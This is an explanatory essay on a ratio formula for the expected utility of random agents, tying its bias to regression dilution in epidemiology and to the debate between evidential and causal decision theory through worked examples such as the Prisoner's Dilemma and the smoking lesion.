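If action 1 instead pays 10 in the 80% world and 6 in the 20% world, we would expect 1,000 runs to include about 400 payments of 10 and 100 payments of 6 for action 1. These average (4,000 + 600) / 500 = 9.2. The formula gives the same value, (0.5 × 10 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 6 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 9.2. A record-keeper could therefore estimate the value without knowing ζ, p, or even which version of the program was running each time.

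With the original payments, the record would show 10 for every action 1 and 5 for every action 2. The averages for the two actions would be the world-level values, 8.4 and 6.6, only if each entry were the average utility of the world where the run took place. The auditor's payments would produce such a record, with about 400 payments of 9 and 100 payments of 6 next to action 1.

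## How much of an action's effect does the ratio formula miss?

Kosoy's objection to the ratio formula was that it gives an answer even when there is only one possible world. Suppose the program's owner knows exactly which program is running. It tosses a fair coin between action 1, which pays 10, and action 2, which pays 5. The world-level utility, which averages over the coin toss, is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. With a single world there is nothing else to average over, so

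E[u p_a] / E[p_a] = u p_a / p_a = u,

and both actions score 7.5. A program that always took action 1 would earn the owner 5 more than one that always took action 2, but the difference between the scores is zero.

The score of 7.5 is the utility to expect from this world after learning that the coin produced action 1, since the toss tells the owner nothing new about the world. However, two equal scores look like a comparison between the actions. If the program were deterministic and always took action 1, the score of action 2 would be 0/0, and the owner would at least notice that there was nothing to compare. With the coin, both scores are defined, and the owner may conclude that the actions are equally good. Nothing in u and p supports that conclusion. Payments of 15 and 0 would also average 7.5, and so would payments of 5 and 10, which put action 2 ahead. Kosoy took the existence of a score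 in this case as a sign that the formula would lead to behaviour like that of EDT.

When there are several worlds, the ratio values usually differ, and they reflect part of the difference between the payments. The size of that part depends on how much the action probabilities vary from world to world.

### A second run in the same world

Suppose that each action b has a payment v_b that is the same in every world, so that u = Σ p_b v_b. (If the worlds where the agent leans towards an action are also better or worse for some other reason, the ratio formula has a further problem, which is separate from this one.) Putting this sum into the ratio gives

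E[u p_a] / E[p_a] = Σ v_b E[p_a p_b] / E[p_a], summed over all the actions b.

The term E[p_a p_b] has a simple meaning. Draw a world from the prior and run the program in it twice, with fresh random numbers each time. Within a world the two runs are independent, so the chance of getting a and then b is p_a p_b. Averaging over the worlds gives E[p_a p_b]. Dividing by E[p_a], the chance that the first run produces a, gives

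E[p_a p_b] / E[p_a] = P(the second run produces b, given that the first produced a).

The ratio value of a is therefore the average payment for the second run, given that the first run produced a.

In the example with the 80% and 20% worlds, if the first run produces action 1, the 80% world has probability 0.8. The second run then produces action 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

| First run | Chance of action 1 on the second run | Chance of action 2 on the second run | Average payment for the second run |
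|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.68 × 10 + 0.32 × 5 = 8.4 |
| Action 2 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.32 × 10 + 0.68 × 5 = 6.6 |

These are the ratio values from before. The identity holds even if the program runs only once. The second run appears because a world's utility is the expected utility of a fresh run in that world. The formula therefore conditions on the action from one run but, in effect, takes the utility from another. The two runs share only the world, so the first action affects the score only as evidence about which version is running.

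This also explains the one-world case. If the owner already knows the version, the first run provides no evidence about the second, which earns 7.5 on average whatever the first did.

### Two actions

With two actions, a single number describes the whole loss. Write m for E[p_1], the overall probability of action 1, and V for the variance of p_1, which measures how much the probability of action 1 differs between worlds:

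V = Var(p_1) = E[p_1²] − m².

The chance that the second run produces action 1, given that the first did, is

E[p_1²] / m = (m² + V) / m = m + V/m.

If the first run produced action 2 instead, the chance is

E[p_1(1 − p_1)] / (1 − m) = (m − m² − V) / (1 − m) = m − V/(1 − m).

Subtracting the second from the first gives

V/m + V/(1 − m) = V / (m(1 − m)).

Call this ρ. Getting action 1 on the first run, compared with getting action 2, raises the chance of action 1 on the second run by ρ, and lowers the chance of action 2 by the same amount. The second run's average payment therefore changes by ρ(v_1 − v_2), which means that

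gap between the ratio values = ρ × gap between the payments, where ρ = Var(p_1) / (E[p_1](1 − E[p_1])).

In the example, p_1 is always 0.3 away from its average of 0.5, so V = 0.09. Since m(1 − m) = 0.25, ρ = 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36, and the gap of 5 between the payments appears as a gap of 0.36 × 5 = 1.8.

ρ is the correlation between the outputs of two runs in the same world. Let a variable equal 1 when a run produces action 1 and 0 when it produces action 2. Its variance is m(1 − m), and the covariance between its values on the two runs is E[p_1²] − m², which is V. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives ρ.

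Statisticians use the same quantity when they sample people in groups, such as the residents of several villages. A world corresponds to a village, and a run to a resident. *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?* defines the intra-cluster correlation as the correlation between two observations from the same cluster. If observations are independent within each cluster, it equals the variance of the cluster averages divided by the total variance. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* explains that the correlation definition also applies to yes-or-no results, with two patients in one cluster as the observations. In the example, differences between the worlds contribute 0.09 of the total variance of 0.25, and the coin tosses inside them contribute 0.16, so the worlds account for 36% of the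 variance.

A village's size is the same for everyone who lives there, so its intra-cluster correlation is 1. The same is true of a deterministic agent's output. If p_1 is always 0 or 1, then p_1² = p_1, so V = m − m² = m(1 − m) and ρ = 1. The ratio values are then the payments, provided that the agent takes each action in some world. At the other extreme, ρ is 0 when p_1 is the same in every world. This happens when there is only one world and the agent is random, but also when a million worlds differ in weather and tax rates and the agent tosses a coin with the same bias in all of them.

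Between these extremes, the gap closes faster than one might expect. In the table, the two versions of the program are still equally likely and the payments are still 10 and 5.

| Probability of action 1 in the two versions | ρ | Gap between the ratio values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.64 | 3.2 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
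| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If a program departs from its usual action one time in ten, the ratio formula already misses more than a third of the gap, because ρ depends on the square of the distance between the versions. In this symmetrical case, ρ is the square of the difference between the two probabilities, (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64.

The gap between the ratio values also depends on the prior. In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, if the owner becomes 90% sure that the 80% version is running, then m = 0.74, V = 0.0324 and ρ is about 0.17, so the gap falls from 1.8 to about 0.84. At 99% it is about 0.11. The ratio values become less informative about what the actions pay, even though the payments haven't changed and the owner knows more about the program. For a deterministic agent with fixed payments, the gap would stay at 5 however sure the owner became, until one action's probability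 reached zero and its ratio value became undefined. With a random agent, the gap shrinks gradually instead, which is harder to notice.

### When the loss matters

Variances can't be negative, so ρ can't be either. When ρ is positive, the action with the higher payment also has the higher ratio value. So with two actions and fixed payments, the ratio formula ranks the actions correctly unless the agent's action probabilities are the same in every world, in which case it gives both actions equal values.

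Both scores move towards the same point. From the chances above, one can write the ratio value of action a as

ρ v_a + (1 − ρ) E[u].

For action 1 this is 0.36 × 10 + 0.64 × 7.5 = 8.4, and for action 2 it is 0.36 × 5 + 0.64 × 7.5 = 6.6. The second run behaves as if it copied the first with probability ρ and otherwise took an action at random with the overall probabilities m and 1 − m. Moving two numbers towards a common point by the same proportion brings them closer together but can't reverse their order.

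The size of the gap matters when someone compares it with another quantity, such as a price. Suppose a technician offers, for a price of 3, to change a program that always takes action 2 into one that always takes action 1. The change is worth 5, so the owner should accept and gain 2. An owner who relied on the ratio values would value the change at 1.8 and refuse.

This mistake depends on leaving the price out of u. If the program's owner had to pay a fee of 3 every time it took action 1, the payments after the fee would be 7 and 5, and the formula would shrink the gap between them from 2 to 0.72. It would shrink the fee along with the benefit, so action 1 would still come out ahead. The formula misleads the owner when it is applied to only one side of a comparison.

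### Three actions can change places

With three actions, the ratio formula can rank the actions in the wrong order. In one example, three worlds are equally likely, and the payments are 10 for action 1, 8 for action 2 and 0 for action 3.

| World | p_1 | p_2 | p_3 | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent takes action 1 only in the first world and action 2 only in the second, so the ratio values of these actions are the utilities of those worlds, 5 and 8. Action 3 is possible in the first and third worlds, and its ratio value is (0.5 × 5 + 1 × 0) / 1.5, or about 1.67. Action 1 pays the most, but action 2 has the highest ratio value, so an agent that chose by ratio value would earn 8 instead of 10.

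The chances for a second run show where the reversal comes from.

| First run | Second run: action 1 | Second run: action 2 | Second run: action 3 | Ratio value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 5 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Action 3 | 1/6 | 0 | 5/6 | 1.67 |

Where the agent might take action 1, it is equally likely to take action 3, so half the weight in action 1's score goes to an action with zero utility. Where the agent takes action 2, it does so with certainty, so action 2's score is its full utility. With three actions, unlike with two, an action's score depends on which of the other actions the agent might take instead.

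The example works for a wide range of probabilities. Let q be the probability that the agent takes action 1 in the first world, and 1 − q the probability that it takes action 3 there. The ratio value of action 1 is then 10q, which is below 8 whenever q is less than 0.8. So the order is wrong even if the agent takes action 1 three times out of four in the only world where it ever takes it.

The ratio formula can even rank the best action last. This happens with the same payments if there are two equally likely worlds. In the first, the agent takes action 1 with probability 0.2 and action 3 with probability 0.8, for a utility of 2. In the second, it takes actions 2 and 3 with probability 0.5 each, for a utility of 4. Actions 1 and 2 have ratio values of 2 and 4, and action 3 has a ratio value of (0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 4) / 1.3, or about 2.77. Action 3 pays nothing but ranks above action 1, which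 pays 10, because the agent often takes action 3 in the second world, where action 2 raises the average.

There is a limit to how bad the ranking can get. Write R_a for the ratio value of a, and multiply it by the payment v_a and by the action's overall probability. Since E[p_a] R_a = E[u p_a], adding up these products gives

Σ E[p_a] v_a R_a = Σ v_a E[u p_a] = E[u Σ p_a v_a] = E[u²].

The payments and the ratio values both average to E[u] when weighted by the actions' overall probabilities. Their weighted covariance is therefore E[u²] − E[u]², the variance of u. This is positive if utility differs at all between worlds, so the two lists tend to rise together and at least one pair of actions must be in the right order. With two actions, there is only one pair, so it must be in the right order. With three, two of the three pairs can be wrong. In the last example, action 1 ranks below both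 of the others, and only actions 2 and 3 are in the right order.

The ratio formula can still rank actions correctly when there are three of them. Suppose each of three equally likely worlds favours a different action, which the agent takes with probability 0.8, and the other two actions have probability 0.1 each. Every action then mixes equally with the others, so whichever action came first, the second run repeats it with probability 0.66 and produces each other action with probability 0.17. For payments of 10, 8 and 0, the ratio values are 7.96, 6.98 and 3.06. Each value is 0.49 times as far from the average of 6 as the corresponding payment, so the order is correct. The formula can reverse the order only if the agent mixes some actions more than others.

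### The same effect in statistics

Epidemiologists call this kind of shrinkage regression dilution bias, or attenuation. It arises when they relate an outcome to something they can measure only with random error.

The slope of a linear regression line is the expected difference in the outcome for each extra unit of the predictor. In the two-version example, utility is 9 where p_1 is 0.8 and 6 where p_1 is 0.2. Both points lie on the line u = 5 + 5p_1, whose slope of 5 is the gap between the payments. Someone who can't observe p_1 might instead use the action from a single run as the predictor, recorded as 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. Because this predictor has only two possible values, the fitted line passes through the average utility at each, which is 6.6 at 0 and 8.4 at 1, so its slope is 1.8. This slope is smaller because a single run is a noisy measurement of the program's tendency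 to take action 1.

Morgan, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Reflection on modern methods*, give the general rule. If the outcome depends linearly on a true value, and a researcher observes that value plus a random error, the slope shrinks by the factor

ρ = (variance of the true values) / (variance of the true values + variance of the errors).

For the program this is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.16) = 0.36, as before. Morgan and colleagues assume errors that follow a bell curve and don't depend on the true value. The error in a single run doesn't fit these assumptions, since in the 80% world it can only be +0.2 or −0.8. But it averages zero in each world, so it is uncorrelated with p_1 and u, which is all the slope calculation requires.

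Blood pressure is a well-known example. A person's pressure fluctuates from day to day, but the risk of disease depends more on its long-term average, so a single reading corresponds to a single run. *Blood pressure, stroke, and coronary heart disease* (1990) combined nine studies of 420,000 people, who had 843 strokes and 4,856 episodes of coronary heart disease and were followed for an average of ten years. Earlier analyses had related these events to the diastolic pressure (the lower number) recorded at the start of each study. Correcting for random fluctuations made the associations about 60% stronger. A long-term diastolic pressure 5 mm Hg lower was associated with at least 34% less stroke and 21% less heart disease, and one 10 mm Hg lower with at least 56% and 37% less.

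An increase of 60% means that the uncorrected associations were about 1/1.6, or 63%, of their corrected size. Morgan and colleagues found a similar figure in more recent data from UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 people, some 20,000 of whom returned for a second visit an average of 4.3 years later. They estimated that researchers should multiply the slope for a single reading of diastolic pressure by 1.64, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.61.

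The program in the example is less consistent than that, and is more like people's diets. Rutter, Millard and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring regression dilution bias using repeat measurements of 2858 variables*, compared repeated measurements from the same study. For 22 variables based on what participants had eaten in the previous 24 hours, the median agreement between two surveys was 0.35. They point out that a person might report a day's food accurately, and the report would still be a noisy measure of what they usually eat. Similarly, someone who observes action 1 is right about the action, but a single action is a noisy measure of the program's tendency.

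This is also why the problem is specific to world-level utility. Rutter and colleagues warn that the correction is inappropriate when the quantity of interest is the measurement at one particular time. For example, the day's food is the right variable for studying the effect of a large meal on that night's sleep. Similarly, a record that pairs each of the program's actions with the payment for the same run needs no correction.

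Repeated runs of the program would supply the correction factor, just as repeated measurements do. Among 1,000 pairs of runs, about 500 would begin with action 1, and 340 of these (68%) would repeat it. About 500 would begin with action 2, and 160 of these (32%) would switch to action 1. The difference between the two rates is 0.36, and dividing the observed gap of 1.8 by 0.36 gives 5. When the prior already includes each world's action probabilities, as in Kosoy's setting, repeated runs are unnecessary, and a least-squares fit to those probabilities recovers the payments directly.

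Berglund (2012), in *Regression dilution bias*, notes that researchers who only want to test whether a slope is zero need no correction, because the uncorrected slope differs from the true one only by a factor. Similarly, the ratio formula keeps two actions in the same order. But a correction is essential for ranking several risk factors that fluctuate by different amounts, and the owner of two programs could have the same difficulty. If the actions of the first program differ by 5 and its ρ is 0.36, the ratio values differ by 1.8. If the second program is deterministic and its actions differ by 2, its ratio values differ by the full 2. An owner who had time to improve only one program and relied on the ratio values would pick the second, even though there is more to gain from improving the first.

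The three-action reversal also has a counterpart in studies that sort people into categories. The action on the second run corresponds to a person's true category, and the action on the first run corresponds to the category in the researcher's files. The recorded category is an imperfect measure of the true one, and its errors are random in the sense that, once the true category is known, the recorded one gives no further information about the outcome. With two categories, according to *When measurement errors correlate with truth* (1995), such errors always weaken the relationship when there are no other variables to consider. For more than two categories, Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin (1990), in *Does nondifferential misclassification of exposure always bias a true effect*, constructed examples in which random errors exaggerated the estimate for an intermediate category or changed its direction,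 and others in which they reversed the overall trend. Cooper, Powers and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*, still list multiple categories as an exception to the rule that random errors usually make an effect look smaller.

No single correction factor can fix the ranking in such cases. In the example with three worlds, the value of action 1 has to rise from 5 to 10 and that of action 3 has to fall from 1.67 to 0, while the value of action 2 is already correct at 8.

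## Why does the ratio formula behave like evidential decision theory?

Switching to outcome-level utility stops the ratio formula from shrinking the gap between the payoffs. But the formula still counts an action as evidence about which world is actual, and this evidence affects the action's score, as it does in EDT. In two well-known decision problems, this evidence determines which action scores highest.

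### Two runs of one algorithm

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who can't communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use these payoffs for the first player:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

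Their players are identical deterministic agents, so the two actions always match. Suppose instead that the players are two runs of one random algorithm, which cooperates with probability p, and that each run randomizes independently. A reasoner who is unsure of p wants to evaluate the first run's actions. In a world with a given p, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2p, and defecting has an expected payoff of 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1.

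As before, let m be the average of p, V its variance, and ρ = V / (m(1 − m)) the correlation between the two runs. The ratio formula gives

cooperate: E[2p × p] / E[p] = 2m + 2V/m,
defect: E[(2p + 1)(1 − p)] / E[1 − p] = 1 + 2m − 2V/(1 − m).

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 2V/m + 2V/(1 − m) − 1, so

score of cooperating − score of defecting = 2ρ − 1.

Cooperating comes out ahead when ρ is above 1/2. In the first two rows below, the two values of p are equally likely.

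| What the reasoner believes about p | ρ | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.64 | 1.64 | 1.36 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.36 | 1.36 | 1.64 |
| 0.9 for certain | 0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

The recommendation depends on how unsure the reasoner is about p. In both the first and third rows, the two runs choose the same action with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. In the first row, a cooperative first run is evidence that p is 0.9, and so that the second run will probably cooperate too. In the third row, the reasoner already knows p and learns nothing from the first run. If p is either 0.9 or 0.1, the recommendation changes from cooperating to defecting once the reasoner is more than about 83% sure of either value, even though the payoffs and the algorithm stay the same.

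So the rate at which two agents agree is a poor guide to what one agent's action reveals about the other. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that language models can become more cooperative when they receive a signal of how similar they are to the other player. One of its similarity measures is the share of decision-theory questions that two models answer the same way. Two models answering at random would agree on 34.1% of the questions, so part of any score reflects chance agreement.

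### Verdicts on the two runs

A causal decision theorist would say that the first run's action should not change the probabilities of the values of p, because it has no influence on the second run. With those probabilities fixed, cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth 2m + 1, since defecting is better by 1 in every row of the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same argument about two players who are psychological twins. One twin's cooperation is good evidence that the other will cooperate, but does not cause it.

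In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) also favours defecting. Neal's main subject is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it expected the participant to take only that box and leave a second one containing $1,000. If the predictor is reliable enough, EDT recommends taking only the closed box. CDT recommends taking both, because the money is already there or it isn't. Neal argues for taking both boxes with any predictor people could build today. The exception is a predictor that simulates the participant's thoughts, because the participant might then be the simulation, whose choice does affect what goes into the box. This exception doesn't cover the two runs in the dilemma, since neither run's choice affects the other's.

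Soares and Fallenstein take the other side. They argue that identical deterministic agents can't make different choices, so the only possible payoffs are 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. This argument needs adjusting when the runs toss separate coins, because one can then cooperate while the other defects. But the runs still share p. A run's average payoff is

p × 2p + (1 − p)(2p + 1) = 1 + p,

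so an algorithm that always cooperates earns 2, and one that always defects earns 1. If the question is which algorithm to be, cooperating is better by 1, whatever the reasoner believes about p.

The ratio formula mixes these two answers:

2ρ − 1 = ρ × 1 + (1 − ρ) × (−1).

When ρ is 1, it agrees with Soares and Fallenstein, and when ρ is 0, it agrees with the causal theorist. When ρ is between 0 and 1, the gap measures neither the effect of one run's action nor the effect of changing the algorithm.

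An evidentialist could reply that the ratio formula is meant to measure the news an action carries, which depends on what one already knows. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) base a theory of learning agents on this idea. Their agents predict their own actions as well as the rest of the world, treat a choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, and therefore cooperate with an exact copy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, if the agents' hypotheses include the true one, each agent's policy comes close to the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its behaviour correlates with others'.

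The reply is consistent, but it is awkward for random agents, because a run that discovers it has a strong tendency to cooperate loses its evidential reason to cooperate. If both runs discovered this tendency and followed the formula, each would earn 1 instead of 2.

### The smoking lesion

In the second problem, some people have a lesion that makes them more likely to smoke and also damages their health. Smoking itself is harmless and pleasant. Sjölander (2026) points out in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that statisticians would call this confounding, since the lesion affects both the action and the outcome.

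Suppose an agent has the lesion with probability 0.2. The lesion lowers utility by 100, and smoking raises it by 1. The agent smokes with probability 0.9 if it has the lesion and 0.1 if it doesn't. The table gives the probability of each combination of lesion and smoking, followed by its utility.

| | Smokes | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 0.18 (utility −99) | 0.02 (utility −100) |
| No lesion | 0.08 (utility 1) | 0.72 (utility 0) |

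The ratio values are

smoking: (0.18 × (−99) + 0.08 × 1) / 0.26 = −68.2,
abstaining: (0.02 × (−100) + 0.72 × 0) / 0.74 = −2.7.

The formula gives abstaining a much higher expected utility than smoking because 69% of smokers have the lesion, compared with about 3% of abstainers. Yet smoking is better by 1 for everyone, with or without the lesion. If the probability of the lesion stays at 0.2 for both actions, smoking is worth 0.2 × (−99) + 0.8 × 1 = −19, and abstaining is worth 0.2 × (−100) = −20.

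A short derivation connects the two pairs of numbers. The expectation of a product is the product of the expectations plus the covariance. For any action a, therefore,

E[U_a p_a] / E[p_a] = E[U_a] + Cov(U_a, p_a) / E[p_a].

The first term on the right is the average utility of doing a, weighting each world by its prior probability. The second term is positive if the agent is more likely to do a in worlds where a would turn out well, and negative if it is less likely to. The lesion raises the probability of smoking by 0.8 and lowers utility by 100, so the covariance for smoking is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × (−100) = −12.8. Dividing by 0.26 gives −49.2, which lowers the score from −19 to −68.2. For abstaining, the covariance is +12.8, and dividing by 0.74 gives 17.3, which raises the score from −20 to −2.7.

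The same term appears in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating is worth 2p in each world, and the covariance of 2p with p is 2V, so the extra term is 2V/m. When the agent's action has no influence on which world is actual, as in these two cases, the ratio value and the causal value differ by exactly this term.

### Formulas that keep the lesion's probability fixed

Causal decision theorists have proposed several formulas that leave out the covariance. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed Robert Stalnaker's suggestion to replace the probability of an outcome given an action with the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to do a, the outcome would follow." Smoking would not change whether the agent has the lesion, so the probability that it would have the lesion if it smoked is 0.2, and the score of smoking is −19.

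This version runs into trouble when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the lesion costs 100 because it gives a person a 50% chance of a disease that costs 200. It may be untrue of someone with the lesion that they would get the disease if they smoked, and also untrue that they would escape it. Brian Skyrms avoided such conditionals by separating the factors that an agent can't influence from those it might influence. His formula first averages within each combination of fixed factors, and then averages over those combinations with their unconditional probabilities. For smoking, this gives

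0.2 × (0.5 × (−199) + 0.5 × 1) + 0.8 × 1 = −19.

David Lewis used "dependency hypotheses", each specifying how everything the agent cares about depends on its actions. The lesion problem has two, one where smoking has utility −99 and abstaining −100, and another where smoking has utility 1 and abstaining 0. Lewis weighted these utilities by the probabilities of the hypotheses, again without conditioning on the action. In the notation here, a dependency hypothesis is a world together with its list of utilities U_a, and Lewis's formula is E[U_a].

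Judea Pearl's version starts from a causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on others. To represent an action, one deletes the equation that normally determines the action variable and sets that variable to a fixed value. Here, the deleted equation is the one that makes smoking depend on the lesion. Pearl writes such an intervention as do(a). Sjölander likewise defines CDT as choosing the act with the highest expected utility under an intervention.

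Pearl's *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* shows that an intervention is equivalent to moving probability between worlds. Suppose the joint probabilities are 0.18 for smoking with the lesion, 0.08 for smoking without it, 0.02 for abstaining with it, and 0.72 for abstaining without it. Conditioning on smoking divides the 0.74 on abstaining between the two smoking worlds in proportion to their probabilities, which gives 0.69 with the lesion and 0.31 without it. Intervening to make the agent smoke moves the probability of each abstaining world only to the smoking world with the same past, which gives 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.2 with the lesion and 0.08 + 0.72 = 0.8 without it.

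Dividing the probability of each outcome by p_a, the probability of the action given the past, gives the same result: 0.18 / 0.9 = 0.2 and 0.08 / 0.1 = 0.8. The ratio formula multiplies by p_a instead.

### Weighting records by 1/p_a

It follows that someone who keeps records of a random agent can work out the causal values from them. Each time the agent takes action a, the record-keeper multiplies the utility by 1/p_a, using the probability of a in that world. They enter 0 whenever the agent does something else. The average over all entries approaches

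Σ ζ(w) p_a(w) × U_a(w) / p_a(w) = Σ ζ(w) U_a(w) = E[U_a].

Among 1,000 agents in the lesion problem, we would expect 180 smokers with the lesion and 80 without. The plain average of their utilities is the ratio value, −68.2. If we weight each smoker by the inverse of their probability of smoking, the 180 count as 180 / 0.9 = 200 and the 80 count as 80 / 0.1 = 800. The average becomes (200 × (−99) + 800 × 1) / 1,000 = −19. If we weight each abstainer by the inverse of their probability of abstaining, the 20 with the lesion count as 200 and the 720 without it count as 800, and their average utility is −20.

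The record-keeper doesn't need to know who has the lesion, only the probability with which each agent was going to smoke. But every action must have a positive probability in every world. If agents with the lesion always smoked, the record would contain no abstainers with the lesion, and weighting could not make up for the missing entries. A deterministic agent always leaves such gaps, so its record alone does not determine the causal values. Very small probabilities also make the estimate vary widely from one record to the next. If agents without the lesion smoked one time in a thousand, each smoker among them would count as 1,000 people.

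Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, holds that causal models have settled which probabilities belong in expected utility. In one of Pearl's examples, plain conditioning would lead patients to avoid the doctor to make serious illness less likely. Causal models do settle how to calculate a causal value once the causes are known, but not whether that value should guide every choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with p equal to 0.9 or 0.1, causal weighting gives 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, and Soares and Fallenstein would reject the recommendation to defect.

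Lewis, who favoured CDT, called the wider debate "hopelessly deadlocked". Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, proposes to resolve it by defining causation partly by its role in constraining the conditional probabilities that EDT uses. On this proposal, evidentialists should usually agree with causal theorists about realistic cases, and causal theorists should accept the evidentialist answer in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem.

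### Does it help to know one's own p?

Some evidentialists argue that EDT already recommends smoking if the agent knows itself well enough. Suppose the lesion causes people to smoke by giving them a craving. Someone who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking gives them no more. This argument is called the tickle defence, after a thought experiment in which a tickle in the agent's little finger reveals the hidden fact. Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent needs no actual tickle, because a common cause could affect its choice only through its beliefs and desires. If the agent knows these, its action gives it no further evidence about the cause.

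For a random agent, the argument has an exact form. Take only the worlds where p_a has a particular value, c. Within this group,

E[U_a p_a] / E[p_a] = c E[U_a] / c = E[U_a].

If the agent knows its probability of smoking, p, then the action's probability cancels in the ratio formula, and there is no covariance between that probability and utility. When p is 0.9, smoking scores −99 and abstaining scores −100. When p is 0.1, the scores are 1 and 0. Smoking scores higher in both cases, so the agent should smoke, as CDT recommends.

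This works even if p is an imperfect sign of the lesion. If 100 people each smoke with probability 0.9 and 70 of them have the lesion, we would expect 63 smokers with the lesion and 27 without, and 7 abstainers with the lesion and 3 without. The share with the lesion is 70% in both groups, so smoking provides no further evidence of the lesion.

However, the agent has to know p almost exactly. Suppose it is 90% sure that its p is 0.9 and 10% sure that it is 0.1. The ratio values are then −97.8 for smoking and −50 for abstaining, so the formula still strongly recommends abstaining. It would recommend smoking only if the agent were about 99.9% sure that its p is 0.9, and few agents could know their own tendencies so precisely.

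Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, also points out that the defence doesn't explain how the agent comes to know its beliefs and desires, or whether these are the ones it has before or after deliberation. The difference matters because deliberation changes what the agent is likely to do. For example, if an agent learns that its p is 0.9 and then decides to smoke because the score is higher, its p is no longer 0.9.

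Skyrms modelled this process for Newcomb's problem and found that the agent can get stuck. His argument carries over to the lesion. Let x be the agent's current probability of smoking, which rises when smoking has the higher evidential score and falls when abstaining does. Smoking has the higher score only when the lesion is less than 0.01 more probable given smoking than given abstaining. At the start, x is 0.26 and the difference between these two probabilities is 0.665. Suppose the difference is proportional to x(1 − x), so that it shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either action. Then x falls until it reaches about 0.003, where the difference is 0.01 and the two scores are equal. If x fell further, smoking would have the higher score and x would rise again. Deliberation therefore ends with the agent nearly certain to abstain, although CDT recommends smoking.

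Huttegger's solution is to assume that the evidential link fades during deliberation, whatever the agent is inclined to do, and doesn't return. In the lesion problem, smoking would eventually have the higher score, and x would rise to 1. Huttegger shows that the agent in Newcomb's problem ends up taking both boxes, and concludes that EDT and CDT conflict only when an agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out its decisions. These results depend mainly on the assumption that the link fades, though. That assumption describes an agent that learns, while deliberating, everything it could learn from its action, and the 99.9% threshold shows how demanding that is.

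The agreement also doesn't extend to every problem. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, applies Huttegger's model to a traveller who must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already decided where to wait and is good at predicting travellers. Surviving adds 10 to the traveller's utility and fleeing subtracts 1. Plain EDT recommends staying, because Death will probably be in whichever city the traveller chooses and staying avoids the loss of 1. One deliberative version of CDT recommends fleeing with probability 0.474. Khan finds that the model's result depends on exactly how the agent learns about itself, and that it matches the causal answer only with further, questionable assumptions.

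The tickle defence also undermines the evidentialist case for cooperating with a copy. An agent that knows its own p assigns an expected utility of 2p to cooperating and 2p + 1 to defecting, so the same self-knowledge that makes smoking permissible also makes defecting the better choice.

### When fixed facts determine the action

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment proposes that an agent should follow EDT if facts it can't influence already determine what it will do, and CDT if they don't. An agent that is unsure should take a weighted average of the two theories' scores, with weights that depend on how likely it thinks the first case is.

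Kment uses EDT because of examples by Arif Ahmed, such as the following bet. You are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do. You can raise your arm or keep it down, and the payoff depends on whether the laws and yesterday's state of the universe together guarantee that you will keep it down.

| | The past and the laws guarantee that the arm stays down | They do not |
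|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

Raising your arm pays $9 more in each column, and you can't influence which column is the right one, so CDT recommends raising it. But if you raise it, the past and the laws can't have guaranteed that you wouldn't, so you will lose $1. If you keep it down, you will win $1. Kment agrees with Ahmed that you should keep it down. In Kment's view, the larger payoffs for raising it don't matter, because winning the $10 requires a combination of act and past that could not have occurred. Fusco (2023) defends CDT against a related challenge based on determinism, emphasizing the role of natural laws as predictors.

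How Kment's distinction applies to a random agent depends on the source of the randomness. A world with p = 0.9 allows both smoking and abstaining. If the coin toss is truly random, no earlier fact determines the action, and the agent should use the causal values of −19 and −20. But most programs calculate their "random" numbers from a starting number, called a seed. The seed determines the action before the agent deliberates, so on Kment's view the agent should use EDT and abstain, even if its uncertainty is exactly the same as it would be with a truly random toss.

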